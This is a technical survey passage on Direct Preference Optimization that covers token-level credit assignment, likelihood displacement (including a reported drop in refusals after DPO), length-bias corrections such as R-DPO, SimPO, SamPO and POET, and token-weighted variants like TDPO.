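*Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally that the chain rule applies to every distribution over finite token sequences, so $\pi^*$ is autoregressive whether or not the derivation is written that way. The probability of the next token is the total probability of all responses that continue the prefix with that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that share the prefix. In the example above, A comes first with probability 0.807 and follows an initial A with probability 0.881, and the product is the 0.711 in the table.

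*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) works this out for energy-based models in general. It constructs a one-to-one correspondence between models that score whole sequences and models that score next tokens, and shows that this correspondence is a special case of the value equation used above.

The next-token probabilities in this conversion depend on sums over all possible continuations, which nobody can compute for real text. A trained network can only approximate them, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes. This limits every autoregressive model, whichever loss it is trained with. Introducing autoregression after the derivation doesn't exclude any policy that DPO could otherwise represent. If Autoregressive DPO has an advantage, it must come from its different preference model and how well that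 model assigns credit to tokens.

### How well DPO assigns credit

The optimal policy assigns credit to tokens correctly, but a single preference pair gives little information about the correct assignment. Token margins of 0.4, −0.8, 1.7 and 0.1 give the same loss as four margins of 0.35, because both sets sum to 1.4. In the two-token example, comparisons among all four responses would determine the correct assignment, because several of them share a first token. With only two responses per prompt, the policy has to generalise from similar text elsewhere in the training data.

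Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a Pythia-2.8B model they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about an entry-level job offer of \$38,000, changed the salary to \$250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The rewards singled out both errors and stayed about the same for the other tokens. This is encouraging, but it's a qualitative result from a few examples, and they call for larger studies.

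*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a less favourable example, in which DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of a response pair. It marked down some obvious errors, such as a wrong number, but missed subtler ones. This too is a single example, from a paper that proposes a competing method. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward changes during training. It gradually approaches the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlap only partly with the top 20% at the end.

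Rafailov and colleagues also tested the token-level reading indirectly. If the log-ratios are advantages, searching for a probable response under the DPO policy amounts to searching for a high-reward response. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. On 256 held-out summarisation prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The gain fits the theory, but beam search also helps ordinary summarisation models, so it is weak evidence that DPO has learned to assign credit to tokens well.

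### When the chosen response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out. Log-ratios of −3.5 and −4.9 would therefore give the same loss as the 1.5 and 0.1 in the four-token example, even though both responses would be much less probable than under the reference model. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the loss also falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the paper calls the displacement benign if these are about as good as the chosen response and catastrophic if they are much worse.

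Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, with a one-token answer. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and the lost probability went mostly to harmless variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained most included "Yes".

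A one-token response has only one margin, so it makes no difference whether the sum is inside or outside the sigmoid. The DPO and Autoregressive DPO losses are therefore identical here, and uniform token weights can't be the cause of this result.

DPO can make the chosen token less probable because tokens share parameters. If training could adjust every logit independently, DPO would raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. The chosen token would then always become more probable. In a real network, a token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so any component the two unembeddings share cancels out.

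Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1). Moving the hidden state in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". If "Yes" started out more probable than "Never", a small step therefore lowers the probability of "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^w$ and $H^l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response. The score is

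$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^w, H^l \rangle - \lVert H^w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable, which is a simplification, but the prediction held up. They trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different percentiles of the score. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost probability, and with the lowest scores they gained. Edit distance, an earlier candidate, did not predict the effect.

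DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when refusals are labelled as better. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT answer unsafe prompts twice, labelled refusals as better, and trained each model on its own answers with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

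Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less. These are small models from 2024, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

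Other explanations probably describe contributing causes. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a decline is expected when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. The log-ratio averaged over the reference model's own samples equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If the chosen responses resemble those samples, their average log-ratio must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their summarisation experiment, the chosen responses' implicit rewards fell after such fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning isn't necessary for the effect.

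Another mechanism is the squeezing effect, which *MaPPO* (2025) describes as all responses except the most confident one losing probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and training directly lowers only the third. The gradient raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first token's logit rises most. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The second token has lost more than half of its probability, although training did not lower it directly. This can happen at any position after the responses diverge, because the chosen response then has no token with the same prefix to offset the effect.

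*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing is worst when the rejected responses come from a source other than the policy and are improbable under it. It recommends making them more probable before DPO. Sampling responses from the policy should reduce the problem but doesn't guarantee safety, since the refusal experiment used such responses.

DPO also treats the two responses unequally, because the slope of its loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.08 and the rejected one 0.02, the slope is four times as steep for the rejected one. *AdaDPO* rebalances the updates with coefficients computed from the policy's probabilities. In preliminary tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO in 81% of the hyperparameter settings.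 *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Early tokens and equal lengths

A policy can also have the right total margin and still start its responses badly. In the four-token example, the cumulative margins are 0.4, −0.4, 1.3 and 1.4. After two tokens the margin favours the rejected response, and only the third token reverses this. But the policy has to generate the first two tokens before the third.

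In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "reward-generation gap" for the mismatch between the training objective and token-by-token generation. They trace part of this gap to DPO giving early tokens no more weight than the far more numerous later ones, even though the model is least certain at the start of a response and an early mistake affects everything after it.

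Their remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss. They justify it with the value equation. For a response cut after $k$ tokens, the reward so far plus the value of the state reached is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(s_i, y_i) + V(s_{k+1}) = V(s_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}.$$

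If annotators compared prefixes by this quantity, $V(s_1)$ would cancel and training on prefixes would have the same optimal policy as DPO. But the equation holds wherever the two responses are cut, so it doesn't explain why equal lengths should work better than unequal ones.

Annotators compare complete responses, so POET also depends on the preference label staying correct after truncation. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having a model complete the truncated responses and scoring the results with a reward model. The ranking was the same as the original in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a separate test with 1,000 pairs, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected prefixes appeared early and then levelled off.

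They then trained four models with DPO, with and without POET. The table gives win rates in per cent, before and after adding POET.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
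| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The gains are large for the two base models and mixed for the two instruction-tuned ones. POET shortened the responses by 11% to 19%, which may explain some of the lower plain win rates, since judges tend to favour longer ones. In a safety test, where a refusal usually shows in the first few words, POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama.

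POET can also make results worse. On one dataset, where 93.8% of the rankings survived truncation, it lowered the length-controlled win rate of SimPO, a length-normalised variant of DPO, by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to unreliable labels, but SimPO gained 4.2 points on the Mistral model, even though fewer rankings (91.4%) survived there. They also warn against using POET when the decisive evidence comes at the end, as in mathematics. If the correct cookie answer is the longer one, truncation could remove the 6 that made it correct.

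Most of POET's benefit probably comes from removing the difference in length between the two responses in each pair, rather than from focusing on early tokens. Shortening alone is not enough, since cutting each Mistral response to half its length gave a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%, well below POET's 24.7%. SamPO, which corrects for length by using a random subset of tokens from the whole response, reached 22.4%, achieving about four fifths of POET's improvement over DPO. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight but leaves the lengths unequal, reached only 15.1%.

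## Response length in the DPO loss and its corrections

If most of POET's benefit comes from giving both responses the same length, unequal lengths must do some harm in DPO, probably for two reasons. The loss adds up one log-ratio per token, so length affects the margin independently of quality. Annotators also tend to prefer longer answers, and a policy can learn that preference from their labels whatever the loss formula. Of the four main corrections, R-DPO mainly counteracts the annotators' preference, while SimPO, length-normalised DPO and SamPO change how the loss combines tokens.

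### How the number of tokens enters the margin

The log-ratio of a response equals its number of tokens $T$ times the average log-ratio of its tokens, $\bar\ell$. The DPO margin is therefore

$$d = \beta\,\big(T^w\, \bar\ell^w - T^l\, \bar\ell^l\big).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and every token of both responses has a log-ratio of 0.01, so the policy makes each token about 1% more probable than the reference model does. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their log-ratios are 2.0 and 1.0, and the margin is 1.0. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the observed label a probability of 0.73, even though the log-ratio per token is the same in both responses. Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length gives 0.01 for both, so the margin is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

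DPO's derivation is exact at the optimum for responses of any length, so summing the per-token log-ratios is not an error. Before the optimum, though, the sum also accumulates small drifts unrelated to quality, and these add up to more in a longer response.

This can distort other quantities that researchers compute from the margin. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) estimate how noisy the preferences are for each prompt. They construct a case in which two prompts have the same average response length and the same margin per token, but response lengths vary more for one prompt. An estimate based on summed log-ratios assigns more noise to that prompt, while one based on averaged log-ratios treats both alike.

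### Does the sum favour long responses or short ones?

Sources disagree on how response length affects DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* repeats a common argument that DPO favours long responses because they receive more gradient updates. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), who proposed SamPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the chosen response's reward when it is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter.

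Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also expect summing over tokens to produce longer outputs, but from the opposite premise. Their loss has no reference model, so it uses plain log-probabilities, which are never positive. A long response therefore tends to have a lower sum, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank a long chosen response above the rejected one. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, claim that part of the reward gap reflects length but don't give a direction.

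The sign of the log-ratios explains much of the disagreement. The table repeats the case above with a log-ratio of 0.01 or −0.01 for every token, and with either the 200-token or the 100-token response chosen. The weight, $\sigma(-d)$, scales the gradient for the whole pair.

| Log-ratio of each token | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | margin 1.0, weight 0.27 | margin −1.0, weight 0.73 |
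| −0.01 | margin −1.0, weight 0.73 | margin 1.0, weight 0.27 |

In the first row, the longer response has the higher implicit reward, so DPO looks biased towards length when treated as a reward model. But the next gradient step gives 2.7 times as much weight to the pair in which the shorter response won as to the other pair, which pushes the policy towards shorter responses. Negative log-ratios reverse both effects. They are common because chosen responses often lose probability during DPO training, so the push can change direction during a single run.

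The argument about gradient updates concerns the number of terms each response contributes to the gradient. At the start of training, all log-ratios are 0 and both pairs have a weight of 0.5, but a 200-token response still contributes twice as many terms as a 100-token one.

The length of the trained model's responses has to be measured from its outputs, because a larger margin for long responses does not necessarily make the token that ends a response less probable.

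### Annotators who prefer longer answers

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured annotators' preference for longer responses in MultiPref, a public dataset that records which annotator made each judgment. Removing ties left 30,847 judgments by 227 people on 10,461 pairs. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. The longer response won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time.

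Biased labels can change a policy even when differences in token count play no part. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues ended each response with a first name and simulated annotators with a preference of about 1.0 in log-odds for names usually given to women. The reference model used such names half the time, and after DPO a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used them 96% of the time. A name takes up only a few tokens in either response, so adding up log-ratios can't explain the shift.

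A moderate preference for length can have a large effect on DPO's optimal policy when $\beta$ is small. If the labels make a long response worth 0.99 more in reward than an equally good short one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long one by $e^{0.99/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 20,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training stops well before this optimum but moves towards it.

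A longer answer is sometimes better, but annotators may also prefer it simply because they like length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels can't separate these two explanations. If the reward of every long response in any fitted model rises by some amount, and every annotator's liking for length falls by the same amount, the predicted probability of every judgment stays the same. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the preference for length to remove, and can't show from the preference data alone that a correction is right.

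### R-DPO: a price per token

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a penalty $\alpha T$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The derivation then runs as before, except that solving for the reward gives an extra term $\alpha T$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(d + \alpha\,(T^w - T^l)\big)\Big].$$

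When the longer response wins, the added term is positive, so length explains part of the label and the pair has less influence on the policy. The pair has more influence when the shorter response wins. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a difference of 100 tokens, the weights at the start of training are 0.38 and 0.62 respectively, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO.

R-DPO corrects for annotators' preference for longer responses, but it doesn't undo the effect of summing log-ratios over tokens. In the example with 200-token and 100-token responses and a log-ratio of 0.01 per token, R-DPO raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.5, whereas averaging the log-ratios would reduce it to 0.

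Park and colleagues reported win rates up to 20% better than DPO's on summarisation and dialogue when they controlled for length. But the result depends on choosing $\alpha$ well. With $\beta = 0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.005 makes a response that is 100 tokens longer but equally good about 150 times less probable at the optimum, while an $\alpha$ of 0.02 makes it about 500 million times less probable.

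BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, adds a term of the same form but learns its coefficient during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(d + b\,(g^w - g^l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is 1 if a response has the attribute that the developer wants to neutralise, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $b$ represents the annotators' bias towards that attribute, and can be shared by all annotators or separate for each. If $g$ were the number of tokens and $b$ were fixed at $\alpha$, the loss would be the same as R-DPO's.

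The data don't determine the average bias, so it depends on where training starts. Training starts from the reference model with $b = 0$, and in practice $b$ absorbs most of the shared bias before the policy does. The trained policy therefore stays closer to the reference model's rate of long responses, including any bias already in that rate.

### SimPO and length-normalised DPO: averages

SimPO uses the average log-probability of a response as its reward and drops the reference model:

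$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T^w} \log \pi_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T^l} \log \pi_\theta(y^l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin. The model assigns the observed label a probability above one half only when the chosen response scores more than $\gamma$ higher than the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The sums are −160 and −100, so the chosen response's total is 60 lower even though its tokens are more probable on average. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, SimPO's margin is $2 \times 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.1$ and the weight is 0.52. The scaled difference in averages is still 0.1 short of $\gamma$, but the chosen response isn't penalised for its extra 100 tokens.

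Meng, Xia and Chen reported that SimPO outperformed DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. SimPO also needs less memory because it doesn't load a second model. However, its loss no longer follows from the RLHF objective and doesn't explicitly limit drift from the starting model.

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar\ell^w - \beta\,\bar\ell^l\big)\Big].$$

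This loss still has an approximate justification. Replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with $\beta$ times the average log-ratio per token. Solving for the best policy then gives a reward difference of

$$r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l) = \beta\,(\bar\ell^w - \bar\ell^l) + \beta\left(\frac{1}{T^w} - \frac{1}{T^l}\right).$$

The loss omits only the last term, which is small for responses of ordinary length. With $\beta = 5$ and lengths of 200 and 100 tokens, it is −0.025. Length-normalised DPO therefore comes close to solving an RLHF problem, but in that problem a 2,000-token response can drift ten times as far in total from the reference model as a 200-token response for the same penalty.

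Averaging also gives each token's gradient a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-d)/T$, where $d$ is the normalised margin and $T$ is the response length, so a token counts for less in a long response. If two responses start with the same tokens but differ in length, the gradients on those tokens no longer cancel as they do under DPO. For example, if the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the shared tokens get an upward push proportional to 1/200 and a downward push proportional to 1/100. This makes the shared beginning less probable, even though it can't be the reason for the annotator's choice. SimPO's gradient has the same property.

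### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

SamPO keeps the sum but draws the same number of tokens from both responses. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter response. At each training step the method picks $m$ positions at random from the longer response and uses all positions of the shorter one. If $S^w$ and $S^l$ are these sets of positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i \in S^w} \ell_i^w - \beta \sum_{i \in S^l} \ell_i^l\Big)\right], \qquad |S^w| = |S^l| = m.$$

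In the case above, 100 of the chosen response's 200 tokens contribute a total of 1.0, which equals the rejected response's total, so the margin is 0. Unlike POET, which keeps only the beginning of the longer response, SamPO can draw tokens from anywhere in it.

SamPO's expected margin is $m\beta\,(\bar\ell^w - \bar\ell^l)$, which is $m$ times the length-normalised margin for the same $\beta$. The two margins therefore have the same sign on average, but SamPO's is larger for pairs of long responses. Sampling also adds noise, because it can omit a token that contributes much of the margin. Lu and colleagues reported improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

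### A test with real annotators

The original results for R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO all date from 2024, and most rely on judges that favour longer responses. Ferrara and colleagues compared the methods more recently on MultiPref. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times with each method and generated responses to 300 held-out prompts. For R-DPO they lowered $\alpha$ from the published 0.02 to 0.005.

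They measured the average number of tokens and a "held-out gap". For the gap, they used the policy's implicit reward to predict the annotators' labels on new pairs of responses. The gap is the accuracy on pairs with one long and one short response minus the accuracy on pairs with responses of similar length. A positive gap suggests that the policy has learned to use length as a cue.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
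|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one coefficient | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's responses and 68 to the larger one's. R-DPO removed most of this increase, but its gap became negative. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that R-DPO reversed the bias, making the policy prefer short responses. That is plausible, but a gap of −0.04 means only that the predictions were 4 percentage points less accurate on pairs of different lengths, and such pairs might be harder to predict for other reasons. A smaller $\alpha$ would presumably have brought the gap closer to zero.

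The published value of 0.02 did much worse because it weighted pairs very unequally by length. When the two responses differed by 100 tokens, a pair started with a weight of 0.88 if the shorter one won and 0.12 if the longer one won. The policy's responses shrank to 138 tokens. They also used Markdown formatting more often than DPO's, at a rate of 0.70 against 0.62, so part of the policy's bias had moved from length to another surface feature that annotators like.

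SamPO's responses were longer than DPO's for the small model and about the same length for the large one (the difference is within the noise). Its gaps were smaller than DPO's, so it weakened the link between length and implicit reward, but it didn't make the responses shorter. This is possibly because DPO's log-ratios were positive, in which case summing them would have given less weight to pairs won by the longer response, and SamPO would have removed that effect. SamPO may also have trained the small model more strongly, since it moved that model further from the reference, with a KL divergence per token of 0.044 against DPO's 0.033.

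BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's increase in length and brought the gap closest to zero in both models. However, the paper that reports this comparison also proposed BA-DPO and chose a gap of zero as the criterion for success. Its reward-model judge can't establish whether BA-DPO is better, because for the 8B model it ranked the methods in order of response length. The comparison still shows that equalising token counts doesn't remove a preference for length in the labels.

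### What normalisation does to quality

Evidence is mixed on whether length-normalised losses improve response quality. Khorasani and colleagues found large gains with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also state how strongly they prefer a response. Their method subtracts a margin based on that strength and divides by the estimated noise for the prompt. According to a reward model, it beat DPO on 55.8% of 800 prompts with summed log-ratios and 65.3% with averaged log-ratios. The averaged version's responses were also 4% shorter than DPO's.

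Most of that difference seems to come from the combination, not from averaging alone. With the strength margin but no noise estimate, the win rate was 54.8% with sums and 56.6% with averages, a difference within the sampling error. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 16.4% for DPO, 17.8% for averaging with the strength margin, and 21.6% for the full method. SimPO scored 15.3%, below DPO, although the reward model had rated its responses above DPO's 58.9% of the time on HelpSteer3. These results come from only one random training seed per method.

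An ablation in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* provides evidence against length normalisation. The paper's method, AttentionPO, weights each token by the model's attention to it, then multiplies the weighted average by the response length. The ablation removes that multiplication, which leaves a length-normalised loss. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

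| Benchmark | Multiplied by length | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 52.1 | 44.6 |

The change in $\beta$ was probably not responsible, because the normalised run's value of 2.0, divided by a response length of about 360 tokens, is 0.0056 per token, close to the 0.005 used before. The paper suggests that the normalised loss optimises the average reward per token and neglects the total.

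Shorter responses would also fit the pattern, because only the length-controlled score rose. The test used a single model and a loss that already weighted tokens unequally, so the result may not apply to ordinary length-normalised DPO.

The same experiments include R-DPO and SimPO as baselines, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and neither consistently beat DPO. SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on both starting models (32.3% against 22.9% and 56.8% against 49.0%) but a lower MT-Bench score on both (6.13 against 6.54 and 6.51 against 6.73). On every benchmark, R-DPO scored below DPO when training started from the base model and above DPO when it started from the instruction-tuned model.

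### Normalised losses in released models

Developers of several released models have nevertheless chosen length normalisation. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared several preference losses for their open models and adopted length-normalised DPO because it performed best. Liquid AI (2025), in *LFM2 Technical Report*, lists length-normalised preference optimisation as one of three post-training stages for its small models. Some researchers also use it by default. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, use it throughout and cite an earlier finding that it beats DPO, but don't repeat that comparison.

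The most detailed recent case is Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. Prignano and colleagues trained it with length-normalised DPO for 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with $\beta = 5$. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Some reasoning traces run to tens of thousands of tokens, so summing the log-ratios over tokens could turn tiny drifts into very large margins. Averaging over a response of 5,000 tokens reduces the effective $\beta$ to 0.001 per token.

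With a context limit of 128,000 tokens, the model's scores on all seven mathematics benchmarks tested rose by 4 to 9 points after this stage. With a limit of 64,000, three rose and four fell. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition-style problems, the score rose from 59.4% to 66.0% with the higher limit and fell from 57.2% to 52.3% with the lower one.

This suggests that the responses became longer despite the normalisation. Before DPO, the higher limit added at most 2.5 points on any benchmark. After DPO, it added between 5.6 and 13.8 points, as one would expect if many responses were now reaching the lower limit. The evidence is indirect, since the evaluations at the two limits also differed in how many requests ran at once. There was also no run with ordinary DPO for comparison, so it is unclear whether summing would have produced better or worse scores.

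All of these corrections keep DPO's basic structure. In the four-token example, both responses have the same length, so R-DPO, BA-DPO and SamPO give the same margin as DPO, 1.4, while length-normalised DPO divides it by four to get 0.35. Every token still has the same weight, and each loss compares the two responses only once.

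## Weighting tokens within a single comparison

In the cookie example, the rejected answer lost because of one wrong number, but DPO gives that number the same weight as the words around it. Several methods keep DPO's single comparison and let some tokens count for more than others. Most of their losses fit one template. For one preference pair,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T^w} a_i^w\, \ell_i^w \;-\; \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T^l} a_i^l\, \ell_i^l \;-\; \delta,$$

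where $a_i$ is the weight of token $i$ and $\delta$ is an optional offset. DPO sets every weight to 1 and the offset to 0. Length normalisation uses the uniform weight $1/T$.

If neither the weights nor the offset depends on the policy being trained, the update to each token is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,a_i$. The weight $a_i$ is specific to each token, but the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every token in the pair.

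Temporal decay is the simplest choice of weights. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises D²PO as multiplying each token's weight by a constant $\gamma$ below 1 to get the next one's. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the margins in the four-token example become 0.40, −0.72, 1.38 and 0.07, and their sum falls from 1.4 to 1.13. The weights depend only on position, so even a wrong number at the 50th token would have a weight of only 0.006.

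### TDPO: an offset from the divergence at each prefix

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* introduces TDPO, which leaves every token's weight at 1 and adds an offset. The paper starts from a test of DPO on film reviews, in which the policy drifted from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones.

The derivation first rewrites the Bradley-Terry model in terms of advantages. For a policy $\pi$, let $Q_\pi(s,v)$ be the expected total reward after appending token $v$ to the text $s$ and letting $\pi$ write the rest. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,v)$ over the policy's own next tokens, and the advantage is $A_\pi = Q_\pi - V_\pi$. If the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, it equals $V_\pi(s_1)$ plus the sum of the token advantages, because the intermediate values cancel as they did in the token-level derivation of DPO. Both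 responses share $V_\pi(s_1)$, so

$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i A_\pi(s_i^w, y_i^w) - \sum_i A_\pi(s_i^l, y_i^l)\Big).$$

This has the same form as the regret preference model, in which people compare how good the decisions were rather than the rewards that followed. But because the result is an identity, every pair has the same preference probability as before, and annotators still compare two totals.

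The second step finds a policy. At each prefix, TDPO maximises the expected advantage under the reference model, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from it. The solution reweights the reference model's next-token probabilities by $e^{Q_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$ and divides by a partition function $Z(s)$, so

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

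To get the advantage, subtract the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's next tokens. The term $\beta \log Z(s)$ is the same for every token and cancels at each prefix separately, so the two responses don't need to share prefixes. The average log-ratio remains, and it equals minus a KL divergence:

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s_i,y_i) = \beta\,\ell_i + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_i)\big].$$

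The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's tokens, whereas the RLHF penalty uses the reverse divergence, which averages over the policy's tokens. The forward divergence grows large when the policy gives almost no probability to tokens that the reference model would use, so limiting it should preserve variety in the policy's output.

Let $K(y)$ be the sum of these divergences over all prefixes of a response $y$. The offset is $\delta = \beta\,[K(y^l) - K(y^w)]$. If the four-token example had $K(y^l) = 0.9$ and $K(y^w) = 0.3$, the margin would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and the weight of the pair would rise from 0.198 to 0.310.

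The offset depends on the policy, so it has its own gradient. Training reduces the divergence on the rejected response, as intended, but increases it on the chosen one. A second version, TDPO₂, therefore treats $K(y^w)$ as a constant when computing the gradient and multiplies the offset by a factor $\alpha$, usually 0.5. The theorem supports only the first version, but the second did better in the paper's experiments.

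In the film-review test with GPT-2 Large, both versions reached higher rewards than DPO at the same divergence, but values of $\alpha$ above 1 made the reward hard to improve. On Anthropic's dialogue data with Pythia-2.8B, an automatic accuracy measure was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the first version and 67.3% for the second. Entropy, which measures the variety of sampled responses, was 3.20 for DPO, 4.73 for the first version and 4.92 for the second.

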